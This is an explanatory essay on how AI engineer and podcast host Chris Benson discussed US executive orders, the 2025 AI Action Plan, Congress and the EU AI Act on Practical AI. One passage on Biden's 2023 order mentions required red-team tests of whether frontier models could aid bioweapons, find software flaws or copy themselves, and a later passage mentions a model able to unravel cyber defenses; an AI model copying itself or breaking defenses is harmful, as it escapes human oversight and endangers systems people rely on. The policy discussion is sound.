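# Chris Benson on AI regulation and governance on the Practical AI podcast

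## Who Chris Benson is and how his remarks should be read

Chris Benson is an artificial intelligence engineer in Atlanta, Georgia, who had joined the US defense contractor Lockheed Martin by early 2019. He hosts Practical AI, a weekly podcast on applied AI, with the data scientist Daniel Whitenack. Between 2019 and 2026 he used the show to comment on White House AI policy, the EU AI Act (the European Union's law on AI), ethical principles, and self-governance (the rules and checks that a company voluntarily sets for its own AI). Those conversations repeatedly return to the question of how much oversight a fast-moving technology needs and who should supply it. Benson speaks as an engineer on the military side of the industry, usually off the cuff. His job and the show's format both affect how much weight to give a particular remark.

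Many episodes are interviews. In Fully Connected episodes, the two hosts talk without a guest, usually about recent news, and Benson gives his own opinions at length.

In 2019 and 2020, Whitenack was a data scientist at SIL International, a nonprofit that works on the world's smaller languages. By 2023 he had founded Prediction Guard, whose product lets businesses run and supervise AI agents on their own machines. Practical AI lists the company among its sponsors in 2026. Whitenack therefore has a commercial interest in his argument that companies will have to build their own safeguards. Benson often agrees with him, so this interest is relevant to Benson's remarks too.

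### From strategist to engineer

Benson dates his start in AI to the mid-1990s. According to his biography page on Changelog, the podcast network that carried the show for years, he worked on Accenture's AI team and then built Honeywell's first dedicated AI team as chief scientist for AI at Honeywell SPS. He was chief AI strategist at Lockheed Martin in 2019, when Whitenack introduced him in Practical AI's *The White House Executive Order on AI*. A biography from the software company Domino Data Lab places him on an innovation team in Rotary and Mission Systems, one of Lockheed Martin's operating units. Benson described a strategist's work as largely understanding where a business can use AI and explaining what the technology can do.

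Benson's title in 2020 was principal AI strategist, and in 2023 Whitenack introduced him as a tech strategist. By 2025 he was a principal AI research engineer, and in a 2026 interview he told Practical AI listeners that he was an AI and autonomy engineer at Lockheed Martin. Sessionize's *Chris Benson*, a profile in a directory of conference speakers, gives his specialty as "massively scaled, fully autonomous, all-domain swarm warfare", meaning large groups of uncrewed vehicles that act together on land, at sea and in the air. When he spoke about ethics in 2020, his job included turning principles into company procedure, but by the time of his 2025 and 2026 remarks he was working on military machines meant to run without step-by-step human direction.

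His current job is less certain. When he interviewed the Virginia congressman Don Beyer on May 14, 2026, he introduced himself as a principal AI and autonomy engineer and named no employer. People leave out an employer's name for many reasons, so the omission doesn't show that he had changed jobs. The credit line on the Practical AI page for that interview still lists him at Lockheed Martin, but it is identical to the one on the show's 2025 pages, so it doesn't show where he worked that month.

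### What his disclaimers settle

Benson's employer, Lockheed Martin, sells mainly to governments, above all the US government, whose AI policy he discusses on the podcast. Procurement rules, export controls and secrecy laws govern much of what the company sells and what its staff may say about it. In 2019 Benson said his team worked directly with two Pentagon bodies, DARPA and the Joint AI Center. He said DARPA, the military's advanced research agency, was putting about $2 billion into AI research over several years. The Joint AI Center, then only months old, focused on applying AI rather than researching it and had, he said, $1.7 billion over five years.

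Before discussing the 2019 executive order, Benson told listeners that his opinions were strictly his own and did not represent Lockheed Martin, "because I love my job", and added that he probably would not say so very often. In the Practical AI episode on the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, he gave what he called his "usual disclaimer", saying that the subject could touch on government affairs and the military, that he was speaking only for himself, and that he wanted to keep his job.

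Those statements mean that Benson's remarks on the show are his own opinions and not evidence of Lockheed Martin's position. He is still not an outside observer, and he has been fairly open about withholding some things, so his silence on a topic proves very little. When he said on Practical AI in 2020 that he led AI ethics for the company, he limited himself to material that its communications department had approved for public release. In the summer 2023 episode *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, he mentioned early ethics work in several organizations but held back specifics that could "get me into trouble". In 2025 he said he could almost picture certain large companies lobbying over the infrastructure part of the Action Plan, but declined to name them.

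Benson's job clearly limits what he will talk about and probably influences which problems he notices. Whether it also affects his conclusions is harder to say, but there is no good sign that it dictates them. The most obvious reason for suspicion is his 2019 complaint that the White House order came without new funding, because his team's partners in the Pentagon were handing out AI funds. But Whitenack, then at a nonprofit, had raised the lack of funding first, and Benson disclosed the DARPA connection later in the same conversation. Benson has also criticized his employer's customer, calling the Action Plan "a starkly partisan document" moments after the 2025 disclaimer.

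### Whom the documents bind

The documents that come up on the show differ greatly in legal force, and the hosts do not always keep them apart.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Courts enforce it, and it can bind private companies as well as public bodies. The EU AI Act has that force, as does the Take It Down Act, a US law on non-consensual sexual imagery. In May 2026, Beyer told Benson that the Take It Down Act was basically the only AI bill Congress had passed.

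An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds the agencies, but it applies to companies only where the president uses a power that Congress has already granted, or where agencies write the order into their own rules and contracts. The episode notes to Practical AI's *Government regulation of AI has arrived* describe President Biden's order of October 2023 as having "the force of law in the United States", which is true within those limits. But a later president can revoke an order. In *Taking Stock of the State of AI Regulation in the U.S*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss, two lawyers discuss the withdrawal of Biden's order and the state rules that were emerging. Presidents have kept using executive orders, and CSIS's *Trump Signs Mythos-Inspired Executive Order After Delay* covers one on advanced AI that the Trump administration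 issued on June 2, 2026.

A policy plan such as the AI Action Plan has even less legal force. Its recommendations to agencies bind nobody until an order, a budget or a rule adopts them. Whitenack asked Benson what it meant that this was a plan and not an order. Benson replied that the plan was about removing regulation and named no funding, which addressed its politics and prospects but not its legal force. Whitenack then suggested that the plan could have an indirect effect, because universities and companies applying for federal grants may do better if their proposals fit it.

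The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022, is not law, despite its name. It sets out principles for automated systems but gives nobody a right to sue. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. A company may ignore it unless a customer writes it into a contract, as Whitenack predicted in 2023 that customers would. A company's own principles bind its staff only as firmly as its managers enforce them.

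Pentagon directive 3000.09, which sets policy on human judgment over autonomous weapons, is also closely related to Benson's work. It binds the Defense Department and affects suppliers through what the department will approve and buy. When Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, mentioned it in their 2026 interview, Benson said he was "very familiar with that personally".

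### The episodes

Ten episodes deal most directly with governance. Two of them are conversations with Beyer, a Democrat who began graduate study in machine learning at George Mason University while in Congress. Changelog's *Don Beyer* dates his first appearance to May 2024, and Changelog's *Daniel Whitenack* gives the date of the episode on Biden's order. Practical AI (2024) dates episode 277 to July 10, 2024, so episodes 282 and 293 fall in the second half of that year.

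| Episode | Date | Subject and format |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 2019, after the order of February 11 | *The White House Executive Order on AI*; Fully Connected |
| 96 | 2020 | Writing and applying AI ethics principles; Fully Connected |
| 235 | Summer 2023 | *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*; Fully Connected |
| 244 | November 7, 2023 | *Government regulation of AI has arrived*; Fully Connected |
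| 271 | May 29, 2024 | *AI in the U.S. Congress*; interview with Don Beyer |
| 282 | Second half of 2024 | AI governance |
| 293 | Second half of 2024 | AI governance |
| AI Action Plan episode | 2025, after the plan's release in July | The White House plan; Fully Connected |
| Buchanan interview | 2026 | AI policy and geopolitics; interview with Ben Buchanan |
| 356 | May 14, 2026 | *U.S. Congressman Beyer on AI challenges facing America and the World*; interview |

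Benson touched on neighboring subjects elsewhere, for instance in a July 2022 episode on the geopolitics of AI.

### Who is speaking, and how firmly

Text copies of episodes 34, 96 and 235 don't label the speakers, so a reader has to work out who is talking from the order of turns. Paragraphs don't always alternate between speakers, because one turn can run over several, as Benson's two-paragraph disclaimer does in 2019. Whitenack spoke first in episodes 34 and 235, but Benson did in 96. The reliable clues are lines in which a speaker names the other host or mentions his own employer or past. For example, "Daniel, you absolutely called out the elephant in the room" shows that Whitenack had just made the complaint about the 2019 order's lack of funding.

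The method matters most for a passage in episode 235, where one host attacks the blueprint's call for a human fallback, meaning a person's right to leave an automated system, or appeal its result, and reach a human being. The attack comes just after a break in the recording, and no name appears in it. A few turns later, one host suggests that somebody could make money by monitoring companies' compliance with the NIST framework, and the other jokes that Daniel Whitenack is the father of an industry. By counting back from the joke, we can securely infer that Whitenack suggested the business idea and Benson made the attack.

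The show's own transcripts from 2025 and 2026 label every speaker, but their wording is less reliable. The 2025 text misspells Whitenack's name. In the official transcript of the May 2026 interview, Beyer says that America's defense posture has typically been "very bipartisan", but StationLM's transcript of the same episode, Practical AI's *U.S. Congressman Beyer on AI challenges facing America and the World* (2026), has "very, very partisan". Changelog calls its human-made transcripts "nowhere near perfect", and one gap in the 2020 text falls in the middle of Benson's remarks on satellite surveillance and privacy. An argument that depends on a single word of Benson's therefore needs support from the surrounding sentences.

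The hosts also make mistakes, as people do in conversation. In 2019 Benson said a Pentagon AI strategy was published in 2017, although its title includes the year 2018. In 2025 Whitenack credited the 2019 order to Biden before remembering that it was Trump's. Benson does tend to say when he is guessing. For example, he said he was speculating when he named the officials who might have drafted the 2019 order.

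Benson's agreement with Whitenack varies in strength. Midway through the Action Plan episode, Whitenack predicted that commercial pressure would force companies to regulate themselves. Benson answered "Agreed," which shows only that he had no objection he wanted to raise then. Near the end, Whitenack said that it now fell to practitioners and company leaders to balance innovation and safety. Benson replied that he subscribed to that, and that it "represents where I come from as well", so it is fair to treat that view as his.

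In interviews, Benson mostly asks questions, which are weak evidence of his own views. Some of the questions come from other people. When he asked Beyer whether Congress was thinking about job losses and where regulation might fit, he said he was "channeling" what his own relatives ask him and he cannot answer. The statements he makes around his questions are better evidence of what he believes. Before asking Buchanan how to weigh speed against caution, he said he had seen the Trump administration go in both directions on guardrails, and that he was making the comment himself so as not to put it in his guest's mouth.

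## What he wants from the White House and Congress

Benson has assessed Donald Trump's first executive order on AI, from 2019, and the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan at length on air. Both times he returned to funding, because he thought each document listed plenty of sensible things to do but left out how anyone would pay for them. He has been less clear about what he wants from regulation. He thinks rules would help in some places and get in the way in others, but he has rarely said which.

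### A moonshot without a budget

Trump's order of February 11, 2019, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, fills six pages in the Federal Register. Trump told federal agencies to give AI research priority, open more government data and computing power to outside researchers, train workers, and keep important technology away from rival nations. Benson thought the order well written "all things considered" and felt some sympathy for its drafter, whom he imagined as an expert with few resources. He agreed with most of the headings but found little substance under them. He said on Practical AI that, on research, the order more or less amounted to "Let's go do R&D".

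Benson had hoped for something like John F. Kennedy's 1961 speech to Congress, which set the goal of landing on the moon by the end of the decade. He called AI "every bit as important to the future of the country", and he admired the moon program because it involved the whole society, not just the government and the military. Trump's order came with no money, unlike Kennedy's challenge, which came with funding for NASA. Benson said he failed to see how the White House was leading the way without funding.

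He was right about the money. Trump told the heads of research agencies to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization" but named no figure, and he made the whole order subject to whatever funds Congress provided. American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) reached much the same view a day after the signing, describing the order as a good first step that left research spending and education funding unsettled.

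But no executive order could have satisfied him, because only Congress can appropriate money. Kennedy took his moon speech to Congress because he needed lawmakers to pay for the program. The equivalent in 2019 would have been a large presidential budget request. Benson also overstated slightly when he said the order changed nothing at agencies already shifting funds toward AI. Within 90 days of receiving each year's money, those agencies now had to identify their AI programs, estimate the spending on each, and send the figures to the White House budget and science offices. This bookkeeping was far from a moonshot, but a national program would need the figures.

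He cited China as a country doing it properly. "I truly respect them for doing that," he said of its moonshot-scale effort, adding that he would do the same in China's position. He recommended the book *AI Superpowers*, which his boss had passed on to him, for its argument that Americans overrate their own lead. The comparison rested partly on Whitenack's doubtful claim that China was spending $150 billion on AI by 2030. China's 2017 plan set a target of one trillion yuan, roughly $150 billion, for the size of its core AI industry in 2030, not for government spending. Chinese governments were certainly spending heavily, but the gap in public money was less clear than the hosts suggested.

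Despite this respect, Benson criticized China's AI-driven surveillance in the same conversation, including what he described as a score for every citizen. That was an exaggeration, since China has had a patchwork of local and sector schemes and no single national score. The surveillance was why he was glad to see civil liberties in Trump's order. The order mentions them seven times, mostly as something for agencies to protect while they open up data or remove barriers to AI. Its final section rules out any right that a citizen could enforce in court. Benson wished for more detail but did not elaborate.

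Whitenack then wondered whether the government would regulate the large technology companies that had handled people's data badly. Benson agreed "completely" but immediately turned to worker training, so the exchange is weak evidence that he wanted such regulation in 2019. He said more about immigration. When Whitenack raised the visa troubles of foreign AI researchers, Benson cited Ronald Reagan's image of America as a shining city upon a hill and warned that the country was sending away people who would otherwise help it. Neither mentioned that Trump had told agencies to prefer American citizens for the AI fellowships and training programs covered by the order.

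Benson closed by hoping for a "round two". Congress partly provided one with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a law on federal AI research that it passed as part of a defense bill.

### What "the force of law" meant in 2023

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, was much longer and focused more on risk. The notes to the Practical AI episode on it describe the order as "extensive and detailed" and as having the force of law, but they include no opinion from Benson. They present it alongside the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed the same week at a British summit on AI safety. The notes give the number of countries as 29 and GZERO Media (2023) gives it as 28; the difference is probably the European Union, which also signed. The declaration commits its signatories to human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI, though GZERO's writer called it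 "more of a statement of intent than anything with teeth".

Biden's order did have some legal force, at least where it rested on a power he already held, which is the test in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*.

The president's power over federal agencies is plain, and most of the order concerns them. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for checking whether a model could help somebody build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity, and the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might affect it. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy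 Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, accordingly classes the order as applying mainly to government.

Section 4.2 applied to companies. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, and told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from two groups.

Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Those results had to cover whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, or copy itself. Until the Commerce Department set a better threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

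Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold for reporting a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, along with fast networking inside a single data center. A cluster at that threshold running at full speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are less efficient, so they would take longer.

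Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, but he told the Commerce Department to propose regulations for that first.

Section 4.2 required companies to report information, but it did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model or to pass any test. A company that only used AI to answer its customers' emails had nothing to report under it. So the phrase in the show notes describes the order's instructions to agencies well, but among companies it fits only the few at the top of the industry. In 2025, Whitenack recalled that under the order models above a certain size would be "regulated in a certain way", which makes the duty sound heavier than it was.

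Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legal database Counsel Stack.

### The Action Plan: politics, money and who leads

Three days later, Trump's replacement order called for a plan within 180 days. The White House released that plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on July 23, with about 90 recommended actions. According to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, three executive orders accompanied it. Michael Kratsios, whom Benson had named in 2019 as a likely influence on the first order, was one of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction.

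Benson found parts of the plan inspiring. His biggest objection was that its writers had filtered their good ideas through politics. He told Practical AI listeners that they were "very careful to make sure it would fit" the current climate. For example, he said a Democrat and a Republican would disagree about what "free speech" means, so a promise to protect it in AI models has little definite meaning until somebody in power interprets it. He had also been pleased to find a passage on the quality of datasets until he saw, directly beneath it, the removal of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

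The text supports his main point, but his second example, the recommendation on DEI, is in the free-speech section, where the administration asks NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The section on scientific datasets is fairly technical. Paul, Weiss' *Unpacking America's AI Action Plan* also describes the administration as distrustful of government intervention, especially on algorithmic bias, unless national security is at stake.

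He was less convincing on the plan's third pillar, on diplomacy and security, which he called the most explicitly political of the three. It calls for tighter controls on AI chip exports and for countering Chinese influence. Those goals are political but not very partisan, because Biden had also restricted chip sales to China. In 2026 Beyer pointed out to Benson that Trump then reversed course and let some advanced Nvidia chips go to China.

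Benson repeated his funding complaint from six years earlier almost word for word. Even when he liked a recommendation, he asked, "How are we gonna do that now?" The plan provides no new money, but it does address existing money, which Benson didn't discuss. The administration wants agencies to retrain displaced workers with funds they already control, and to consider how heavily a state regulates AI before giving it discretionary AI grants. The grant recommendation could matter a good deal to a state legislature.

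His charge that the plan subtly picks winners and losers is the hardest to test. He said that most of the recommended work was already going on somewhere, perhaps imperfectly, and that by naming who should now be responsible, the plan favored some organizations over others. He also suspected lobbying by large companies. The infrastructure pillar does favor particular industries, since the administration promises faster permits for data centers and chip factories. AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, had openly submitted proposals during a public comment round early in 2025. But Benson pointed to no sentence that a company had shaped, so his accusation is plausible but unproven.

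He was more specific about which agencies lead. Reading from the part on responding to AI failures and attacks, he noted that the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence came first, and the White House's science, budget and cybersecurity offices only coordinated. He said this "essentially flip flopped" the traditional order. He read the list correctly, but it applies to only one recommendation, on sharing information about weaknesses in AI systems. The first recommendation in the same part has NIST, a civilian body, lead the work with industry on standards for response teams. Biden had also put the Defense Department in charge of AI cyber defense for national security systems, and Homeland Security in charge of it elsewhere.

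The shift toward security agencies is real but smaller than Benson's example suggests. Benson, an engineer at a defense contractor, had little to gain by raising the point. He saw "potentially good and bad" in the shift and said that agencies with different priorities would write different policies.

Benson most liked the administration's support for open-source and open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. But he again found "not a lot of how we're gonna get there". That is a little harsh, since the administration does propose some modest steps. It wants to make large-scale computing easier to buy for startups and academics, many of whom cannot sign the long contracts that cloud providers want, and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

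### Complementing workers without regulating employers

Benson's best argument against the plan came near the end of the episode. Whitenack had praised its promise that AI would complement Americans' work rather than replace it. Benson found this ironic because companies were already using models in place of junior staff and not refilling the positions. A company that looks only at its bottom line will do this whenever a model costs less than a salary. If the government wants a different outcome, it has to give companies a reason to choose it, and Benson thought that reason would probably involve some sort of regulation. But the administration was removing regulation. He said the plan made each point separately, without recognizing the conflict between them.

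The plan does include a good deal on workers. Hujber's summary for SSTI, a nonprofit that works on regional innovation, lists training in AI skills, retraining, and a research hub to study AI's effects on the labor market. The administration also wants the Treasury to clarify that employers can often pay for AI training tax-free. That would encourage training without regulating anyone, which shows a weakness in Benson's reasoning. A government can subsidize the behavior it wants, so the two goals don't strictly contradict each other.

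His practical point about incentives still holds, though. Retraining helps a worker find another job, but the employer saves just as much by cutting the old one. The plan does little to change that. Tax relief for training might change a close decision, but it is unlikely to save a junior job that a model can do for a small fraction of the pay. Benson gave no figures for how many such jobs had gone, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

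Benson also said that Taiwan's central place in chip manufacturing is a large part of why the United States cares about the island's defense, so American success or failure in bringing that industry home would have consequences far outside AI.

### What he told Congressman Beyer

Congress would have to act on most of Benson's requests, and he has discussed Congress most fully with Don Beyer. The notes to their first interview, Practical AI's *AI in the U.S. Congress* (2024), focus more on Beyer than on either host. Beyer had written the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act and was a lead cosponsor of three other AI bills, including one on the risk management framework and one on AI's environmental impact. Two years later, Benson called the interview "very inspirational".

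At their second meeting, in May 2026, Benson asked how Congress would handle jobs, surveillance, and the split between state and federal rules. Beyer wanted a light-touch national framework. Until one existed, he said, the federal government should not stop the states from passing their own rules. He estimated that more than 700 AI bills were pending in the states. He said his transparency bill would require the five or six largest developers to test their models for safety, without the government setting the tests. By his count, a bipartisan House task force had made 80 recommendations and Congress had carried out one. Benson neither endorsed nor objected to any of these proposals on air.

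Benson sided with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in its dispute with the Trump administration. According to Beyer, Anthropic did not want its AI used in autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would not accept a refusal. Benson told Practical AI listeners he found the fight baffling, calling it "a normal business process that went off the wheels". Every company sets terms for the use of its products, he said, and a customer who dislikes them can buy from somebody else. A defense department's wish to keep a supplier's rules from limiting its operations is an understandable reason to change suppliers, and by Beyer's account the department turned straight to OpenAI. Benson's position is notable for someone from the defense industry because it puts a private company's right to set limits ahead of its military customer's wishes.

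When Beyer brought up an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, apparently the well-known one of March 2023, Benson said that, whatever its merits, it had "just no chance" in a world with such different interests. He left open whether a pause would be a good idea if governments could enforce one.

Benson also said he saw nothing inherently partisan in AI, which fits his complaint about the Action Plan. Beyer replied that the word "regulation" itself divides the parties, since Democrats lean toward it and Republicans away from it. If Beyer is right, the less political policy that Benson hoped for at the end of the 2025 episode will be hard to get if it contains any rules. On jobs, Beyer thought a ban on using AI to eliminate particular positions was "probably not even plausible" and preferred public investment. Benson had reached a different answer in 2025 but didn't press it.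 He said that software developers like those in his audience could probably learn new skills, and asked about people who would struggle to.

### Federal policy at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, federal AI policy still rests mainly on executive action. In the spring, the White House sent Congress a set of recommendations for a national AI framework, which a speaker on a Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) webinar described as much more detailed. The recommendations will not become law unless Congress enacts them.

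Security concerns have pulled the administration back toward oversight. Beyer described a "wake up call" in the White House that spring over Mythos, an Anthropic model able to unravel existing cyber defenses, and Trump's June order on advanced AI followed. In *The Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a podcast episode from the law firm Mayer Brown, the hosts and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation discuss the order as a response to AI making it cheaper to exploit old weaknesses on a large scale, which means that operators of critical infrastructure, state and local authorities, and private businesses all have to adjust.

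## Binding law and the EU AI Act

Benson has discussed the EU AI Act in detail twice. In the summer of 2023, when it was still a draft, he doubted that lawmakers could keep up with AI or enforce whatever they wrote. A year later, days after the Act came into force, he thought lawmakers had done fairly well with it.

### The doubts of 2023

Whitenack raised the subject in episode 235 after coming across an open letter in which GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and other organizations asked the EU to ease some of the draft rules. GitHub and Hugging Face host much of the world's freely shared code and AI models. By his account, the signatories objected that the draft treated open-source projects, which other developers build on, too much like commercial products. He also gave the opposing argument that regulators could hardly ignore open-source development if it was the reason risky uses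 were multiplying so quickly.

Benson was reacting to a draft of the Act, and mostly to Whitenack's summary of a complaint about it. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament had endorsed a negotiating position in June 2023 but did not reach a deal with the member states' governments until December 9.

Benson never set out his doubts as a formal argument, but together they imply that a law could do damage and still fail to control anything. Lawmakers know less about AI than the people building it, and they have to write rules for future systems by looking at present ones, so their rules will have bad effects that nobody intended. Developers can also escape the rules by moving the work to another country, which he thought was "quite easy right now" because the technology was changing so fast.

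Benson called himself "conflicted" and did not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. He joked about shooting spit wads at policymakers, then gave them some credit for trying. He thought they were in a tough position between a frightened public and organizations afraid of falling behind their rivals.

He was right that lawmakers were behind. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT), according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Parliament and the governments added the chapter later, but still before the Act passed.

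The technical standards, which show a company how to comply, have been delayed longer. The Commission requested them from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Engineers do much of this work, so politicians' ignorance was only part of the problem.

The EU has since acknowledged some unintended effects too. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 8, 2026), which amends the Act, says that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance "heavier than expected". It also says that the original definition of a safety component risked covering more systems than the danger justified, and that the duty to train staff in AI burdened smaller firms. Benson named no specific effect in 2023, but these are the kind he was worried about. They are mostly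 problems of cost and delay, and legislators were able to address them by amending the law.

### Can developers move out of reach?

Benson's claim about moving abroad is much weaker. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act also covers providers and professional users outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

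A start-up that moves from Berlin to Atlanta but keeps its German customers has the same duties as before. Running the model in Atlanta and sending only the results to Germany wouldn't exempt it, because the Act also applies when a system's output is used in the EU. To avoid the Act, the company would have to give up its European business. The Commission's 2021 proposal already had this reach, so legislators did not add it in response to worries like Benson's.

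A common European law also reduces the benefit of moving between European countries. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, Nathalie Smuha names the fear of diverging national rules as one of the EU's two main reasons for legislating.

The part of Benson's argument that still holds is about enforcement. A regulator has many ways to put pressure on a company with European offices and revenue, but very few that work on a three-person team on another continent that gives its model away. Benson made roughly this distinction when he accepted that an American company doing most of its business at home was in a different position from the many small businesses that work across borders. He expected a lot to depend on enforcement.

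The final law is also less strict on small open-source developers than its critics feared. In 2023 Whitenack cited Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who had warned of massive fines for any model available in the EU without extensive approvals. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk, use a banned practice or come under the transparency rules. A system also counts as on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, though the system itself can be free.

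The Act therefore mostly does not cover a hobbyist who posts a small model for others to try, but it does cover a company that gives away a tool for screening job applicants. Publishers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are lighter for most open-source releases. The letter's signatories got a good part of what they wanted, though it is hard to know how much the letter influenced the outcome.

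### A "pretty good job"

Benson was much warmer about the Act in August 2024. In Practical AI's *Only as good as the data*, episode 282, he went through its history, mentioned that it had drawn criticism, and said, "as a non-legal mind", that it had "done a pretty good job, I think". He was praising the Act for trying to address people's concerns about AI, not saying that it had succeeded. He also called it a treaty, but it is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state.

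Benson gave his main reason when Whitenack asked whether the law could handle uses its drafters had not foreseen. He thought it would do reasonably well because "rather than going after specific applications, they hit categories". This partly answers his worry from 2023, because lawmakers who regulate a type of risk don't have to predict every product that might create it.

The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists four risk tiers. Whitenack was the first to give spam filters as an example of the lowest tier and social scoring as an example of the highest. Benson used both examples and added health care as an example of high risk. The dates below include the 2026 changes.

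| Tier | Example | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Ban | February 2, 2025 |
| High risk: listed uses | Software that sorts job applications | Legal, with duties such as risk management, testing and checks on data | December 2, 2027 |
| High risk: regulated products | Safety components in robot-assisted surgery | Largely the same duties | August 2, 2028 |
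| Limited risk | Image generators | Transparency, such as marking AI-made content | August 2, 2026, with four more months for marking by generators already on the market |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Only a general duty to support staff's knowledge of AI | February 2, 2025 |

Benson said that minimal-risk systems had "zero regulation whatsoever", which is correct except that the Act's staff-training duty applies to them. He was less accurate about the other risk tiers.

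He described the banned tier as mainly AI that sets out to manipulate people's behavior. That is too broad, because a shop's recommendation engine tries to change what people buy and is legal. The ban on manipulation covers only techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. His description is also too narrow, because the EU bans some practices that need not involve manipulation, such as reading employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons) and collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases.

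Benson also read out general-purpose AI as a fifth category, between high and limited risk, but it isn't a risk tier. The rules for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter and have applied since August 2, 2025. They depend on what a model can do and can apply alongside the tiers. For example, the developer of a large language model has duties for the model, and a company that uses it to build software for sorting job applications will have high-risk duties for that software. A company that uses the same model to write birthday greetings may only have transparency duties.

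### Uses, sectors and the way out

Benson's list of high-risk areas included health care, recruitment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The classification depends on what a system is for, so not all AI in those sectors is high-risk, though a listener could easily have concluded that it was.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Systems in the same hospital can therefore be classified differently. One that helps guide a surgical robot is likely to be high-risk as part of a medical device. One that ranks applicants for nursing jobs has a use listed in Annex III. One that predicts how many bandages to order meets neither condition.

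The law targets specific applications more than Benson suggested. Annex III groups high-risk uses under broad areas, but the entries can be quite precise. Under biometrics, for example, Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists remote identification as high-risk but excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The Commission can add uses without a new law, but only within the existing areas and only if they are at least as risky as the uses already listed.

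Apps that create fake nude images of real people were a good test of this. The original eight bans did not expressly cover them, so Parliament and the governments had to amend the Act. The new ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, took effect on December 2, 2026, more than two years after the Act came into force. Benson's answer to Whitenack holds up for new products that resemble old ones but is less convincing for new kinds of harm, which were closer to what Whitenack was asking about.

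Benson did make one good guess, that there was "some sort of remediation process" for a company that worked in a sensitive area but did nothing dangerous. Article 6(3) provides something close to that. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

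The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies, without needing a regulator's approval first. It must document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks for it.

Article 6(3) doesn't fit Benson's example well. He imagined a company saying, "I might be in healthcare, but this is not a high-risk thing." Medical devices usually become high-risk through the product route, where Article 6(3) does not apply. Since the 2026 amendments, a component that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, as long as its failure would not endanger anyone. This exclusion doesn't help a company whose software is itself a medical device that needs outside assessment. Companies have also had to make these judgments without final guidance. The Commission was supposed to publish its guidelines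 by February 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* describes them as still in draft that July.

### Selling to an army and a police force

Benson volunteered that military and national security uses were exempt "across the board". This was useful to mention because he was an engineer at Lockheed Martin, and the exemption meant the law he was praising would barely affect military work like his. But the exemption only covers systems placed on the market or used *exclusively* for military, defense or national security purposes.

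Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the explanatory passage on the military exemption, covers products with both military and non-military customers. If a company sells software for identifying faces in drone video only to an army for military use, the Act does not apply. If it also sells the software to a city police force, it has to make the product comply, though the army can still use it outside the Act. A recital guides interpretation and is not binding on its own, but this one follows from the word "exclusively" in the exemption.

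The police would have far less freedom than the army. Identifying people remotely in recorded footage is a high-risk use. Doing it live in a public place is illegal unless it is strictly necessary for one of a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person or stopping a terrorist attack. Even then, the police need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours.

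If the company had never sold its software to the police, but the army lent it to them for a weekend festival, even that temporary use would bring the system under the Act. The police would be responsible for compliance.

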